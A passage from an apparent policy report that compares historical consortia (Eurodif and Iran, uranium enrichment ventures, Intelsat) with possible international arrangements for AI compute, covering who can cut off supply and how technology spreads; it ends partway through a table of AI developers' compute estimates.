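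Eurodif had wanted Iran as a customer, and it sued over purchases that Iran had failed to make. The 1991 refusal came from the French government, and Arms Control Today mentions no decision by the Belgian, Italian or Spanish shareholders. Those shareholders could hardly have helped Iran, because the uranium could not leave France without the government's permission.

Another French refusal, over material unrelated to Eurodif, supports this reading. Under a 1977 contract, a French company agreed to convert Iranian uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride. In the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010* (2010), Iran's ambassador to the agency complained that the French government had not let the company deliver 50 tonnes of the hexafluoride, despite a court ruling in Lausanne. If the complaint is accurate, France could withhold nuclear material from Iran as easily without a consortium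 as with one.

France also blocked Iran's income from the shares. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's atomic energy organisation in December 2006, and a French decree of February 2007 made payments to it subject to government approval, which the government did not give. Schneider (2009), in *Nuclear France Abroad*, points out the oddity that Iran was earning dividends from enrichment in France while under sanctions for enriching at home, although by then Iran could no longer collect the dividends.

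France was the host state, the majority owner and the owner of the technology, so separating the consortium's power from the host's is somewhat artificial. But every recorded refusal relied on powers that France would have kept as a minority shareholder.

### What the refusal achieved

Iran had little use for the uranium in 1991. Its German-built power station at Bushehr was unfinished and badly damaged by Iraqi bombing, and the French reactors had never been built. Only a small research reactor in Tehran needed enriched fuel, and Argentina had agreed in 1987 to supply it. USIP's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* gives the 1993 delivery as about 50 pounds of 20 per cent enriched uranium, while the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones* gives 115.8 kilograms for the same agreement. The smaller figure is probably the uranium-235 alone, since a fifth of 115.8 kilograms is about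 50 pounds.

France also does not seem to have offered the uranium in return for any promise. Iran had no condition to meet and no power reactors to run, so it had no reason to change its behaviour.

The refusal may still have delayed Iran. A tenth of Eurodif's annual output would have been about 137 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, a large head start towards weapons-grade material. But Iran would have needed centrifuges to enrich it further, and those were harder to get. Eurodif's secrecy about its technology probably slowed Iran more than the lack of fuel did, because Iran did not learn how to enrich uranium from the venture.

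Iran says the refusals taught it to rely on itself. In the 2010 note, the ambassador called it astonishing that a country that owned 10 per cent of Eurodif and had lent a billion dollars at a crucial moment had received no enrichment in return. The note doesn't mention that Iran cancelled its purchases or what it agreed to in 1991. PBS argues that history justified Iran's distrust of France, and that this distrust had nothing to do with the government then in power in Tehran.

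Iran had contacts with the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network in the mid-1980s (Carrel-Billiard and Wing, 2010) and began centrifuge research in 1988, so the French refusal of 1991 can't have caused either. Earlier refusals fit the dates better. The ambassador also complained that in 1980 the United States had blocked a shipment of fuel that was ready for the Tehran reactor, and that Germany had suspended work on fuel for Bushehr. Iran was also at war with Iraq for most of the 1980s, which would have given it a military reason to want enrichment whatever its suppliers did.

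Eurodif seems to have mattered more as an obstacle to later agreements. When Iran, the United States, Russia and France met in Vienna in 2009 to discuss making fuel abroad for the Tehran reactor, Iran demanded that France be left out because it had failed to deliver in the past, according to The Hindu. The deal fell through, and in February 2010 Iran started enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent itself, which it could not have done in 1980.

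### The regional consortium of 2025

Iran's growing capability also changed the kind of consortium it was willing to join. In 2006 Russia was offering it a share in a plant on Russian soil. That October an Iranian official proposed instead that France set up an enrichment consortium in Iran with Eurodif and its parent company Areva. The environmental group Bellona (2006) reported that the proposal took French officials completely by surprise and that they denied any negotiations were under way.

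A similar idea came up again in the talks between the United States and Iran that began in April 2025, mediated mainly by Oman. Iranian officials suggested enriching uranium jointly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at plants in Iran. The neighbours would help pay for the work and could monitor it from inside the plants. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what its power station needed.

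The Americans included a regional consortium in their written offer at the end of May. According to press accounts, the offer would have let Iran keep enriching at low levels only until the consortium was supplying it. On 2 June President Trump said publicly that the United States would allow no enrichment. Iran's foreign ministry said a consortium might be welcome alongside enrichment in Iran but could not replace it.

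The disagreement over location was largely about who could cut off whom. If the plant were abroad, the host could refuse to ship fuel, as France had, and Iran would have given up the domestic plants that protected it against such a refusal. If the plant were in Iran, the partners could withdraw their money and staff, but Iran would keep the buildings and centrifuges. Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American offer on 4 June. He argued that without enrichment Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel, however many power stations it built.

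Iran did not need a consortium to fuel its Bushehr reactor, since Russia supplied the fuel. It wanted an agreement that would bring relief from sanctions and acceptance of its right to enrich, and Washington could grant or refuse both without a jointly owned plant. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had much less to withhold. The proposal lapsed when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. The United States bombed the main enrichment plants on 22 June.

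### Enrichment in the talks since the 2026 war

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. By June, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the nuclear talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, and did not include a regional consortium.

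The two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and offered to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The governments set a deadline of 17 August for a final nuclear agreement and missed it. In October Vice President Vance called for "meaningful" cuts, but Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Washington had dropped its demand for zero enrichment.

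The stockpile was still blocking progress in the talks in late November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute* (2026). Earlier that month, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December, Foreign Minister Araghchi said Iran was still willing to negotiate but did not trust the United States (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

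## After the gas centrifuge: shared enrichment when more states could build

Iran could not enrich uranium when it bought into Eurodif, but three decades later it could. Other states also learned to enrich, mostly with gas centrifuges, and each then had less reason to accept conditions in return for a share in someone else's plant. Doing without the commercial fuel market is harder, and a state that knows how to enrich may still have to buy nearly all its fuel abroad.

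### How many states have enriched uranium

In 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Britain, France and China had joined them by the end of the 1960s, and all five had nuclear weapons. During the 1970s and 1980s the Netherlands, West Germany, South Africa, Japan, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil started enrichment plants, some in secret. South Africa and Argentina gave up enrichment in the 1990s, while Iran and North Korea began enriching in the 2000s.

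The widest count is in *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), a dataset of every known plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material, between 1939 and 2012. It includes pilot plants, laboratories and secret sites, and lists 241 plants in 31 countries, 21 of which built at least one in secret. In the peak year, 1987, 22 countries had 99 plants running. Because these totals include reprocessing plants, fewer than 31 states have enriched uranium. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, which is probably closer to the number that have enriched uranium.

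Fuhrmann and Tkach also found that the number of countries with working plants had changed little since the early 1970s. Joint ownership stayed rare. Only 20 of the 241 plants had owners in more than one country, and 16 of those were in Europe or belonged to Urenco.

Far fewer states enrich enough to sell. IEER (2005), an American research institute, reported that only eight states had produced significant amounts of reactor fuel by around 2005, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. For 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists significant enrichment plants of any kind in 14 states. There is no evidence that Argentina's has produced anything, Japan's is not operating, and the condition of Iran's is uncertain after the attacks of 2025 and 2026. That leaves 11 states with plants known to be running.

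### Why small plants became possible

Krass recalls in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that after the Second World War most governments assumed only the richest industrial countries could afford to enrich uranium. They worried more about plutonium. Their assumption about enrichment was fair for gaseous diffusion. The American plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

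The difference between the two methods comes down to how much each stage achieves. A stage's separation factor, α, is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in its product divided by the same ratio in its waste. Wood and colleagues give it as at most 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. To get from natural uranium to 90 per cent, an operator has to multiply the ratio of the two isotopes about 1,260 times, so the smallest possible number of stages, n, is given by

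$$\alpha^{n} = \frac{0.90/0.10}{0.0071/0.9929} \approx 1{,}260$$

That works out at a minimum of about 1,800 stages for diffusion, against 39 for a centrifuge with a separation factor of 1.2 and 18 for one with a factor of 1.5. Real cascades need more than the minimum, and Wood and colleagues put a first-generation centrifuge cascade at 30 to 40 stages. Every diffusion stage also needs compressors, so a diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant draws about 160, similar to a restaurant. From outside, a small centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building, and it leaks so little gas that inspectors cannot detect the gas from more than a few kilometres away.

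A first bomb takes only about 5,800 separative work units (SWU), a small fraction of what a large reactor needs each year. Urenco's next extension in New Mexico will have 24 cascades with a total capacity of 2.1 million SWU a year. Each cascade will deliver about 87,500 SWU a year, less than a large reactor needs but enough for 15 bombs.

Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

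### Can suppliers keep the ability scarce?

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, concludes that nearly every state could now make a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, because machine tools and engineering knowledge have improved so much since then. American officials had early warning of this. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the contractor Union Carbide reported in the 1960s that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small hidden plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

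Kemp doesn't want to abolish export controls. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarises the case for keeping them, which is that they force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time fixing faults and settle for poorer machines. He adds that 13 of the 20 states Kemp studied had managed without outside help.

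Export controls affect the quality of a state's centrifuges more than its access to them. A rotor's top speed depends on the strength of its material relative to its density, and its output rises with roughly the square of its speed. Exporters can therefore limit a state to slow centrifuges by withholding strong, light materials. But a government that wants a few thousand SWU for a bomb can make up for slow machines by building more of them, whereas a company selling millions of SWU a year would go bankrupt doing so.

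Other specialists think enrichment is still hard. John Carlson (2022), who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, calls the difficulty of developing enrichment or reprocessing a major obstacle to proliferation. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad, some of them from A. Q. Khan's network.

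These cases are awkward for Kemp's argument but don't refute it. States that could buy a design had no reason to invent one, so their purchases don't prove that they needed to buy one. The same applies to Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding that 27 of their 31 countries had help from a foreign state with at least one plant. The cases do show how long the work can take. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987 and did not test a complete cascade of 164 machines until April 2006. Iraq was quicker. It started in 1987, made little progress until German engineers helped, and was testing a modified Urenco design by January 1991. Kemp attributes some of the worst failures to poor management. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions.

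Eliza Gheorghe pays more attention to the sellers in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). When many suppliers compete and no cartel regulates them, buyers can play them off against one another and get sensitive technology on easier terms. The great powers try to stop such transfers. Gheorghe argues that they are most successful when one power dominates the world and least successful when there are several, particularly if those powers are bitter rivals. On this account, controls can tighten again after loosening, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier that only weakened over time.

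West Germany's sale to Brazil and France's deal with the shah fit Gheorghe's account of competing sellers well. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that cooperation had mattered earlier too, because American officials worried that classifying their own centrifuge work would be pointless if the Dutch or West Germans left theirs open. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters began agreeing on common rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

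Kemp and Gheorghe would explain the steady number of states with plants differently. Kemp would say most states held back because they valued good relations with the United States and others more than a weapon, while Gheorghe would give more credit to suppliers that refused to sell. The steady number is consistent with both explanations, and both have similar implications for a consortium. Its members may hesitate for years before building basic centrifuges, and suppliers acting together can lengthen the delay, but a member with a strong enough motive will probably succeed.

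### Angarsk and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre in 2007 at an existing plant in Angarsk, Siberia. Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Each of the three foreign partners took 10 per cent and Russia kept the rest. As at Eurodif, the partners got a claim on enrichment services but no access to the technology. Russia offered the centre for IAEA inspection, which it had not done for its other working enrichment plants, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix F — Enrichment plants*.

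The partners gained little that they could not have bought. Ukraine and Armenia already ran Soviet-designed reactors on Russian fuel when they joined. Under the contract reported by the WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, Ukraine would keep receiving Russian fuel, now made with uranium enriched at the centre. Kazakhstan had no working power reactor, but it had a great deal of uranium ore, and a stake in enrichment offered it a way to sell a more valuable product.

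Russia aimed the centre at countries that did not enrich uranium, but apparently did not require them to give up the right to do so. Ukraine, which had no enrichment plant to close, came closest to giving up that right. In October 2012 its energy minister, Yuriy Boiko, said that Ukraine had promised not to convert or enrich uranium at home, according to a news report reproduced by the WISE Uranium Project. Boiko was discussing a further joint venture in Russia, so the promise may not have been a condition of joining Angarsk.

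Most countries that bought enriched uranium stayed away from shared enrichment. Wood and colleagues noted as early as 2008 that schemes for guaranteed fuel needed customers' support, and most customers were satisfied with the suppliers they had. Iran, by contrast, no longer trusted a foreign host to deliver after Eurodif.

That worry turned out to be reasonable for Ukraine as well. Ukraine owned a tenth of the Angarsk centre in Russia, but this gave it no protection when Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse. It could do so because Westinghouse had spent years adapting its fuel to Soviet-designed reactors.

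The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan was meant to address the same fear of being cut off, though it has no shareholders and so is not a consortium. The agency's board approved it in 2010. Governments and private donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, paid for the uranium, which has been stored at Ust-Kamenogorsk since 2019. The WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* lists 90 tonnes there and 120 tonnes in a separate Russian reserve at Angarsk. The Kazakh stock would fuel one large reactor for about three years.

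A state may buy from the bank if its normal supply has failed for non-commercial reasons, it cannot find another supplier and it is in good standing with IAEA inspectors. It pays the market price and does not have to give up enrichment. The board's decision expressly preserved every member's right to build its own enrichment plants, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, all of which had enriched uranium, still abstained. Many developing countries had feared that a fuel bank would be used to justify denying them the technology. No state is known to have drawn on either reserve.

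The two schemes had to be generous because their organisers had little bargaining power. If the bank had required customers to give up enrichment, a country with a willing commercial supplier could have ignored the bank. The states most likely to want a plant for military reasons would also have ignored it.

### The market since Western buyers turned from Russia

Enrichment was plentiful for most of this period, even though between 2001 and 2013 the United States and France shut three diffusion plants that could together produce 29.5 million SWU a year. The closures left the United States with one commercial plant, owned by Urenco. Centrifuges elsewhere more than replaced the lost capacity, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *More than We Need* projected that world capacity would exceed what reactors needed.

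Four producers now hold almost all of that capacity. The totals below are sums of SIPRI's figures for individual plants in 2025, using the midpoint where SIPRI gives a range.

| Producer | Capacity, million SWU a year | Share of world total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rosatom (Russia) | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco | 17.5 | 27% |
| China National Nuclear Corporation | 11.2 | 17% |
| Orano (France) | 7.5 | 11% |
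| All others | 0.3 | under 1% |

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Western governments and electricity companies began to turn away from Russia's Rosatom, the largest of the four suppliers. A US law of 2024 bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers that end on 1 January 2028. Russia responded that November by temporarily restricting its own exports to the United States. According to Power Magazine, American reactor operators bought 15 million SWU in 2024, 20 per cent of it from Russia. About half came from the four countries where Urenco has plants.

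Urenco plans to add 2.5 million SWU a year at its Dutch, German and American plants, as IPFM's *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) sets out. Orano is adding the same amount in France, with production due to start in 2028, according to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). The combined 5 million SWU a year is more than American buyers got from Russia. But much of the new capacity will arrive around 2030, two years after the waivers end, and European buyers also want to replace Russian supplies.

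China is building faster. Hui Zhang, who tracks its enrichment plants by satellite, expects two new plants to raise China's capacity to about 14.4 million SWU a year by 2027. Another plant at Emeishan would bring it to roughly 16 million. Zhang calculates that 14.4 million would serve the 110 gigawatts of reactors China plans to have by 2030, so most of the new capacity will probably go to Chinese power stations.

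The industry disagrees about how serious the squeeze will be. The World Nuclear Association expects gaps in supply unless companies invest soon, according to World Nuclear News' *Investment decisions needed to avoid fuel cycle supply gaps*. At a conference in March 2026, one speaker warned of a shortage in the early 2030s, while another pointed out that electricity companies had already signed contracts covering their needs up to 2028, 2029 or 2030. Operators can reduce separative work by about 11 per cent if they leave 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.20 per cent, which requires more ore. Across all American purchases, that would save around 1.7 million SWU, over half of what Russia supplied, though not every contract or ore budget would allow it.

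Tight enrichment supply has given the owners of existing plants some leverage over their customers, and that leverage may last. Urenco began building its next American extension in August 2026 and expects the first output in 2032 and full capacity in 2036. A buyer that fell out with Urenco or Orano could not quickly replace the lost supply with a new commercial plant, even if it had the money and the technology. Neither company seems to have used this leverage to ask for new political promises, and most of their customers are in friendly countries.

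The leverage does not apply to Urenco's own members in the same way. A tight market gives Britain, Germany and the Netherlands more reason to stay, because their shares become more valuable. But under the Almelo treaty they still cannot easily threaten one another with a loss of fuel.

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering enrichment at home as a hedge against supply shocks. The US government is paying for new domestic plants, including through a $900 million order from the American company Centrus, whose first new capacity is due in 2029. Orano has applied to build a plant in Tennessee with a capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year, nearly as large as its present one in France. If these projects go ahead, the shortage will have helped create the capacity that ends it, but it also gives governments a respectable civilian reason to acquire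 a technology that could make weapons material.

Japan and North Korea show that the ability to enrich uranium can spread while reactor fuel remains scarce. Japan has had centrifuges for decades, but its commercial plant has produced no enriched uranium since 2019. SIPRI lists the plant's capacity as 75,000 SWU a year, which would meet only about half the needs of one large reactor. Japan therefore depends on foreign suppliers, and a consortium that could guarantee its fuel in a tight market would be offering something it needs. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon has an estimated capacity of only 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, which is commercially negligible but enough for one or two bombs. North Korea has no large power reactors, so nobody can pressure it by withholding fuel for them.

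## Intelsat: a satellite consortium that depended on American rockets

Intelsat's members jointly owned a network of communications satellites, much as Urenco's owners shared enrichment plants. In the 1960s the United States was the only country outside the Soviet bloc with rockets powerful enough to put a satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the Earth. A member that wanted its own network had to either persuade the United States to launch it or help develop a new rocket. Access to launches limited who could build a satellite network, roughly as access to advanced chips limits who can build an AI cluster.

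Some advocates of a multinational AI project admire Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, calls it proof that states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. It is less clear that Intelsat itself kept its members from building competitors, because for most of those years the United States would not launch competing satellites.

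### The interim agreement of 1964

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, with three directors appointed by the President. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best terms they could get. They signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia in Washington on 20 August 1964.

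Each member's quota set its votes and its share of the estimated $200 million cost and of the satellites. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. The European members together had 30.5 per cent.

On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and launches, a proposal needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member, Comsat, held, or 73.5 in all. Comsat could block any proposal, but it needed some European support to pass one, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. If the committee did not agree within 60 days on a budget, contract or launch for the first satellites, the margin dropped to 8.5, and Comsat could then pass the proposal without European votes. Countries that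 joined later could have no more than 17 per cent in total, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent.

Comsat also managed the system and placed the contracts. Members could use inventions from those contracts without paying royalties, except those related to launching. The agreement also left the cost of developing rockets out of the shared budget. Members could vote on where Intelsat bought its launches, but the vote had little effect while there was only one realistic seller.

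Thirteen months after the signing, the White House began using access to American launches to protect Intelsat. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965) set out a policy, approved by President Johnson, that barred American agencies from giving significant help to other countries' communications satellite systems. A country that wanted a launch had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. Two years later, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) made the policy a little more flexible. Officials "may decline" to supply rockets, satellite parts or launches if they judged that the buyer would use them against the single global system. This applied to experimental satellites too, and officials did not have to accept the buyer's stated intentions.

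### The definitive agreement and Article XIV(d)

The Europeans had accepted American control partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

Intelsat required members that used its satellites more to invest more capital. Votes on the board of governors also depended on use, but the text published by the Government of Malta limits any one governor to 40 per cent. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could still block the first route but not the second, so it lost its automatic veto. Comsat stopped being the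 manager in 1979.

The Americans had wanted to rule out regional systems. The compromise was Article XIV(d), printed in full in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). A member that wanted to set up or use a separate international system first had to consult the Assembly of Parties, in which every government had one vote. The Assembly considered whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's, cause "significant economic harm" to the global system, or hinder direct links between members through Intelsat. It had six months to respond and could only make recommendations.

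The article does not define significant economic harm. For purely domestic systems, members had to consult only about technical compatibility. The agreement exempted satellites used solely for national security and did not cover undersea cables.

Unlike Urenco's treaty, the Intelsat agreement allowed members to expel a government that broke its obligations. But Article XIV(d) obliged governments to consult, so a member that consulted and then ignored the advice had arguably met its obligation. Members could also leave on three months' notice, while Urenco's members had to wait more than a decade.

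The agreement set no penalty for going against Intelsat's vote, but the United States could impose one by refusing to launch a satellite. In October 1970 a senior State Department official told the Europeans that the United States would launch their satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding, which they took to mean a two-thirds vote against them. In February 1971 he told them that they needed two-thirds in favour. If all 77 members voted, this raised the number of votes Europe needed from 26 to 52. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change. By September 1971 the United States was saying that it would treat Intelsat's vote as binding, although the agreement called it a recommendation.

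### Symphonie

By then France and West Germany had spent four years on their own communications satellites. In June 1967 they merged two national projects to create Symphonie, a pair of satellites that would serve Europe, Africa and parts of the Americas, and they hoped to launch the first in late 1969. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the two governments presented it as an experiment to qualify for American technical help, but French officials soon made it known that they saw it as the first stage of a working system.

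In 1968 the directors of the Symphonie project asked NASA for a launch. NASA replied in October that it would provide one for a fee if both sides could agree that Symphonie was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any operational successor and chose to rely on Europa II, a rocket that several European governments were developing together.

That choice was expensive and limited the satellite's capacity. Europa II could carry only about 400 pounds to geostationary orbit, so the designers had to drop one of the satellite's three transmitting antennas. Each Symphonie could relay two television channels, compared with 12 for the Intelsat IV satellites that were about to enter service. The estimated cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million by 1970, although the CIA blamed much of the delay on the rule that French and German firms had to get equal shares of the work.

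Although Symphonie was a poor alternative, it improved Europe's bargaining position inside Intelsat years before it flew. The CIA reported that pressure from Symphonie's backers, other European countries and Japan had led Intelsat's members to accept regional systems in principle. Non-American firms, mostly European, had also won between 28 and 37 per cent of the work on Intelsat IV, up from 6 per cent on the previous generation. The CIA thought France and West Germany had been building up their own industry partly to win more of this work.

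Europa II failed on its test flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the Symphonie satellites but could not do so until 1976. France and West Germany went back to NASA and signed an agreement in June 1974. It confirmed that the satellites were experimental and required the two countries to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put Symphonie into regular service. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes stricter terms, which allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones. The satellites went up from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975, more than five years late.

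This is the clearest case of restraint in Intelsat's history. Two founding members had built satellites that might have competed with the consortium, but they gave up using them commercially because only NASA could launch them in time. NASA made this a condition of the launch, and Intelsat's only part was to supply the rule that NASA enforced.

### Ariane and the time it took

Europe's governments had been trying to build a large rocket since the early 1960s, so American conditions did not give them the idea. Britain thought the effort a waste of money and preferred to buy American launches. France wanted independence in any case, and its rocket programme also had a military side. But each new condition from Washington made France's case for independence more persuasive to the other governments. In December 1971 the members of Europe's space research organisation agreed to prefer European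 rockets, whose launches American officials could not refuse, as long as they cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of foreign ones.

European governments agreed in July 1973 to develop the rocket that became Ariane, according to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA). NASA's 1968 letter and the 1971 voting dispute may have prompted the decision, but the Symphonie agreement with NASA cannot have, because it came almost a year later. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and launched the first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional consortium, in 1983.

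Europe thus needed about six and a half years from the decision to the first flight, and ten years to put a working regional satellite in orbit, or nearly 15 counting from NASA's letter. American control of launches was powerful throughout that time, and it might have lasted longer if the terms had been easier to accept.

### The American decision of 1984

The next challenge to Intelsat came in 1983, when several American companies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite operators, for permission to compete with Intelsat. According to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*, the Reagan administration had the applications held while it worked out a policy. On 28 November 1984 Reagan determined that separate international systems were "required in the national interest" (*Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, 1984). The United States would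 still consult Intelsat about each one.

The administration kept some protection for Intelsat. The FCC's decision, in a text published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, sets out a plan to let the new operators sell or lease capacity to private users but keep them off the public telephone network except in emergencies. This restriction was meant to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat, whose main business was telephone calls. At least one foreign authority also had to approve the use of each new system, according to the US Code (2011).

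PanAmSat, a private American company, was the first to get a satellite into orbit under this policy. The United States had stopped using the space shuttle for ordinary commercial launches after the loss of Challenger in 1986. PanAmSat's first satellite went up in June 1988 on the first Ariane 4, according to *A boost for civil and military communications* (2005) by Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches. Arianespace had put 20 PanAmSat satellites into orbit by 2005. Intelsat itself has also been an Arianespace customer since the early 1980s.

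The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. In the 1990s cables took most of Intelsat's telephone traffic between rich countries, which forced Intelsat to cut its prices. It charged all users the same rates, so prices also fell for poor countries, which had few other suppliers and would otherwise have paid much more. Forethought gives this and the end of the Cold War as reasons why rich members stopped supporting the arrangement. In March 2000 an American law ended the President's duty to support the global system, according to notes to the US Code, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

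A small treaty organisation, ITSO, survived to protect what the members still held in common, mainly rights to use certain radio frequencies at certain orbital positions. National governments register those rights and can give them up. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) lists two positions over the Pacific that the members have lost in recent years. In the latest case, the responsible government asked to cancel the registration four days before an amendment strengthening the members' protection took effect.

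### Rival rockets or a change of American policy?

The Ariane rocket flew five years before Reagan's decision, and Eutelsat had a satellite in orbit a year before it. Ariane removed the main obstacle for European governments, because after 1983 the United States could no longer have stopped a regional system by refusing to launch it, however firmly it defended Intelsat.

PanAmSat, by contrast, was an American company and needed an FCC licence whichever rocket it used. A foreign company with an Ariane launch would also have needed American permission to carry traffic to and from the United States, Intelsat's largest user. The United States could therefore still have restricted access to its market after it lost control over launches. Its change of policy probably did more than Ariane to end Intelsat's hold on intercontinental traffic.

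The two causes may be connected. Once Europeans could launch their own satellites, a ban on competition held back American companies more than foreign ones. But Reagan's memorandum does not mention Ariane, and the United States had other reasons to lose interest in protecting Intelsat. Comsat no longer managed the system, and its share of the votes had fallen from 61 to 24 per cent.

Forethought counts Intelsat's near-monopoly among its successes. The evidence that the consortium could restrain its members is weaker, because the monopoly depended first on American rockets and then on American licences. Intelsat itself could withhold access to a network that reached nearly every country. Expulsion would have badly hurt a small state with one ground station and no money for satellites. But the members that wanted to build rival systems were France, West Germany and eventually the United States,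 which had the most traffic to withdraw and were best placed to do without Intelsat.

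## Renting AI compute: who owns it, who can get it and at what price

A state that left an AI consortium in 2026 could approach dozens of companies that rent out AI compute, whereas a European government that wanted to launch a communications satellite in 1970 had one realistic seller. How well the state could do by renting would depend on how much compute the companies had to spare, how soon they could deliver it and what they charged.

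### Who owns the chips

The industry calls Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. At the end of 2025 these five American companies owned 71 per cent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, which Google designs, provided almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

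Ownership of AI compute is less concentrated by company than uranium enrichment, but more concentrated by country. The four main enrichers answer to different governments, so a buyer in a dispute with one can turn to another, whereas all five hyperscalers are subject to United States law.

Epoch AI starts from the sales that chip makers report, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide the chips among owners. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a rough guide to how they perform. Chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so the chips may not be in use until months later. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips, puts a significant minority of the total under "Other" and does not record where chips are.

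These figures count a rented chip under its owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025. The estimates have wide margins of error, especially for the two developers that share chips with a parent company.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent confidence interval |
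|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
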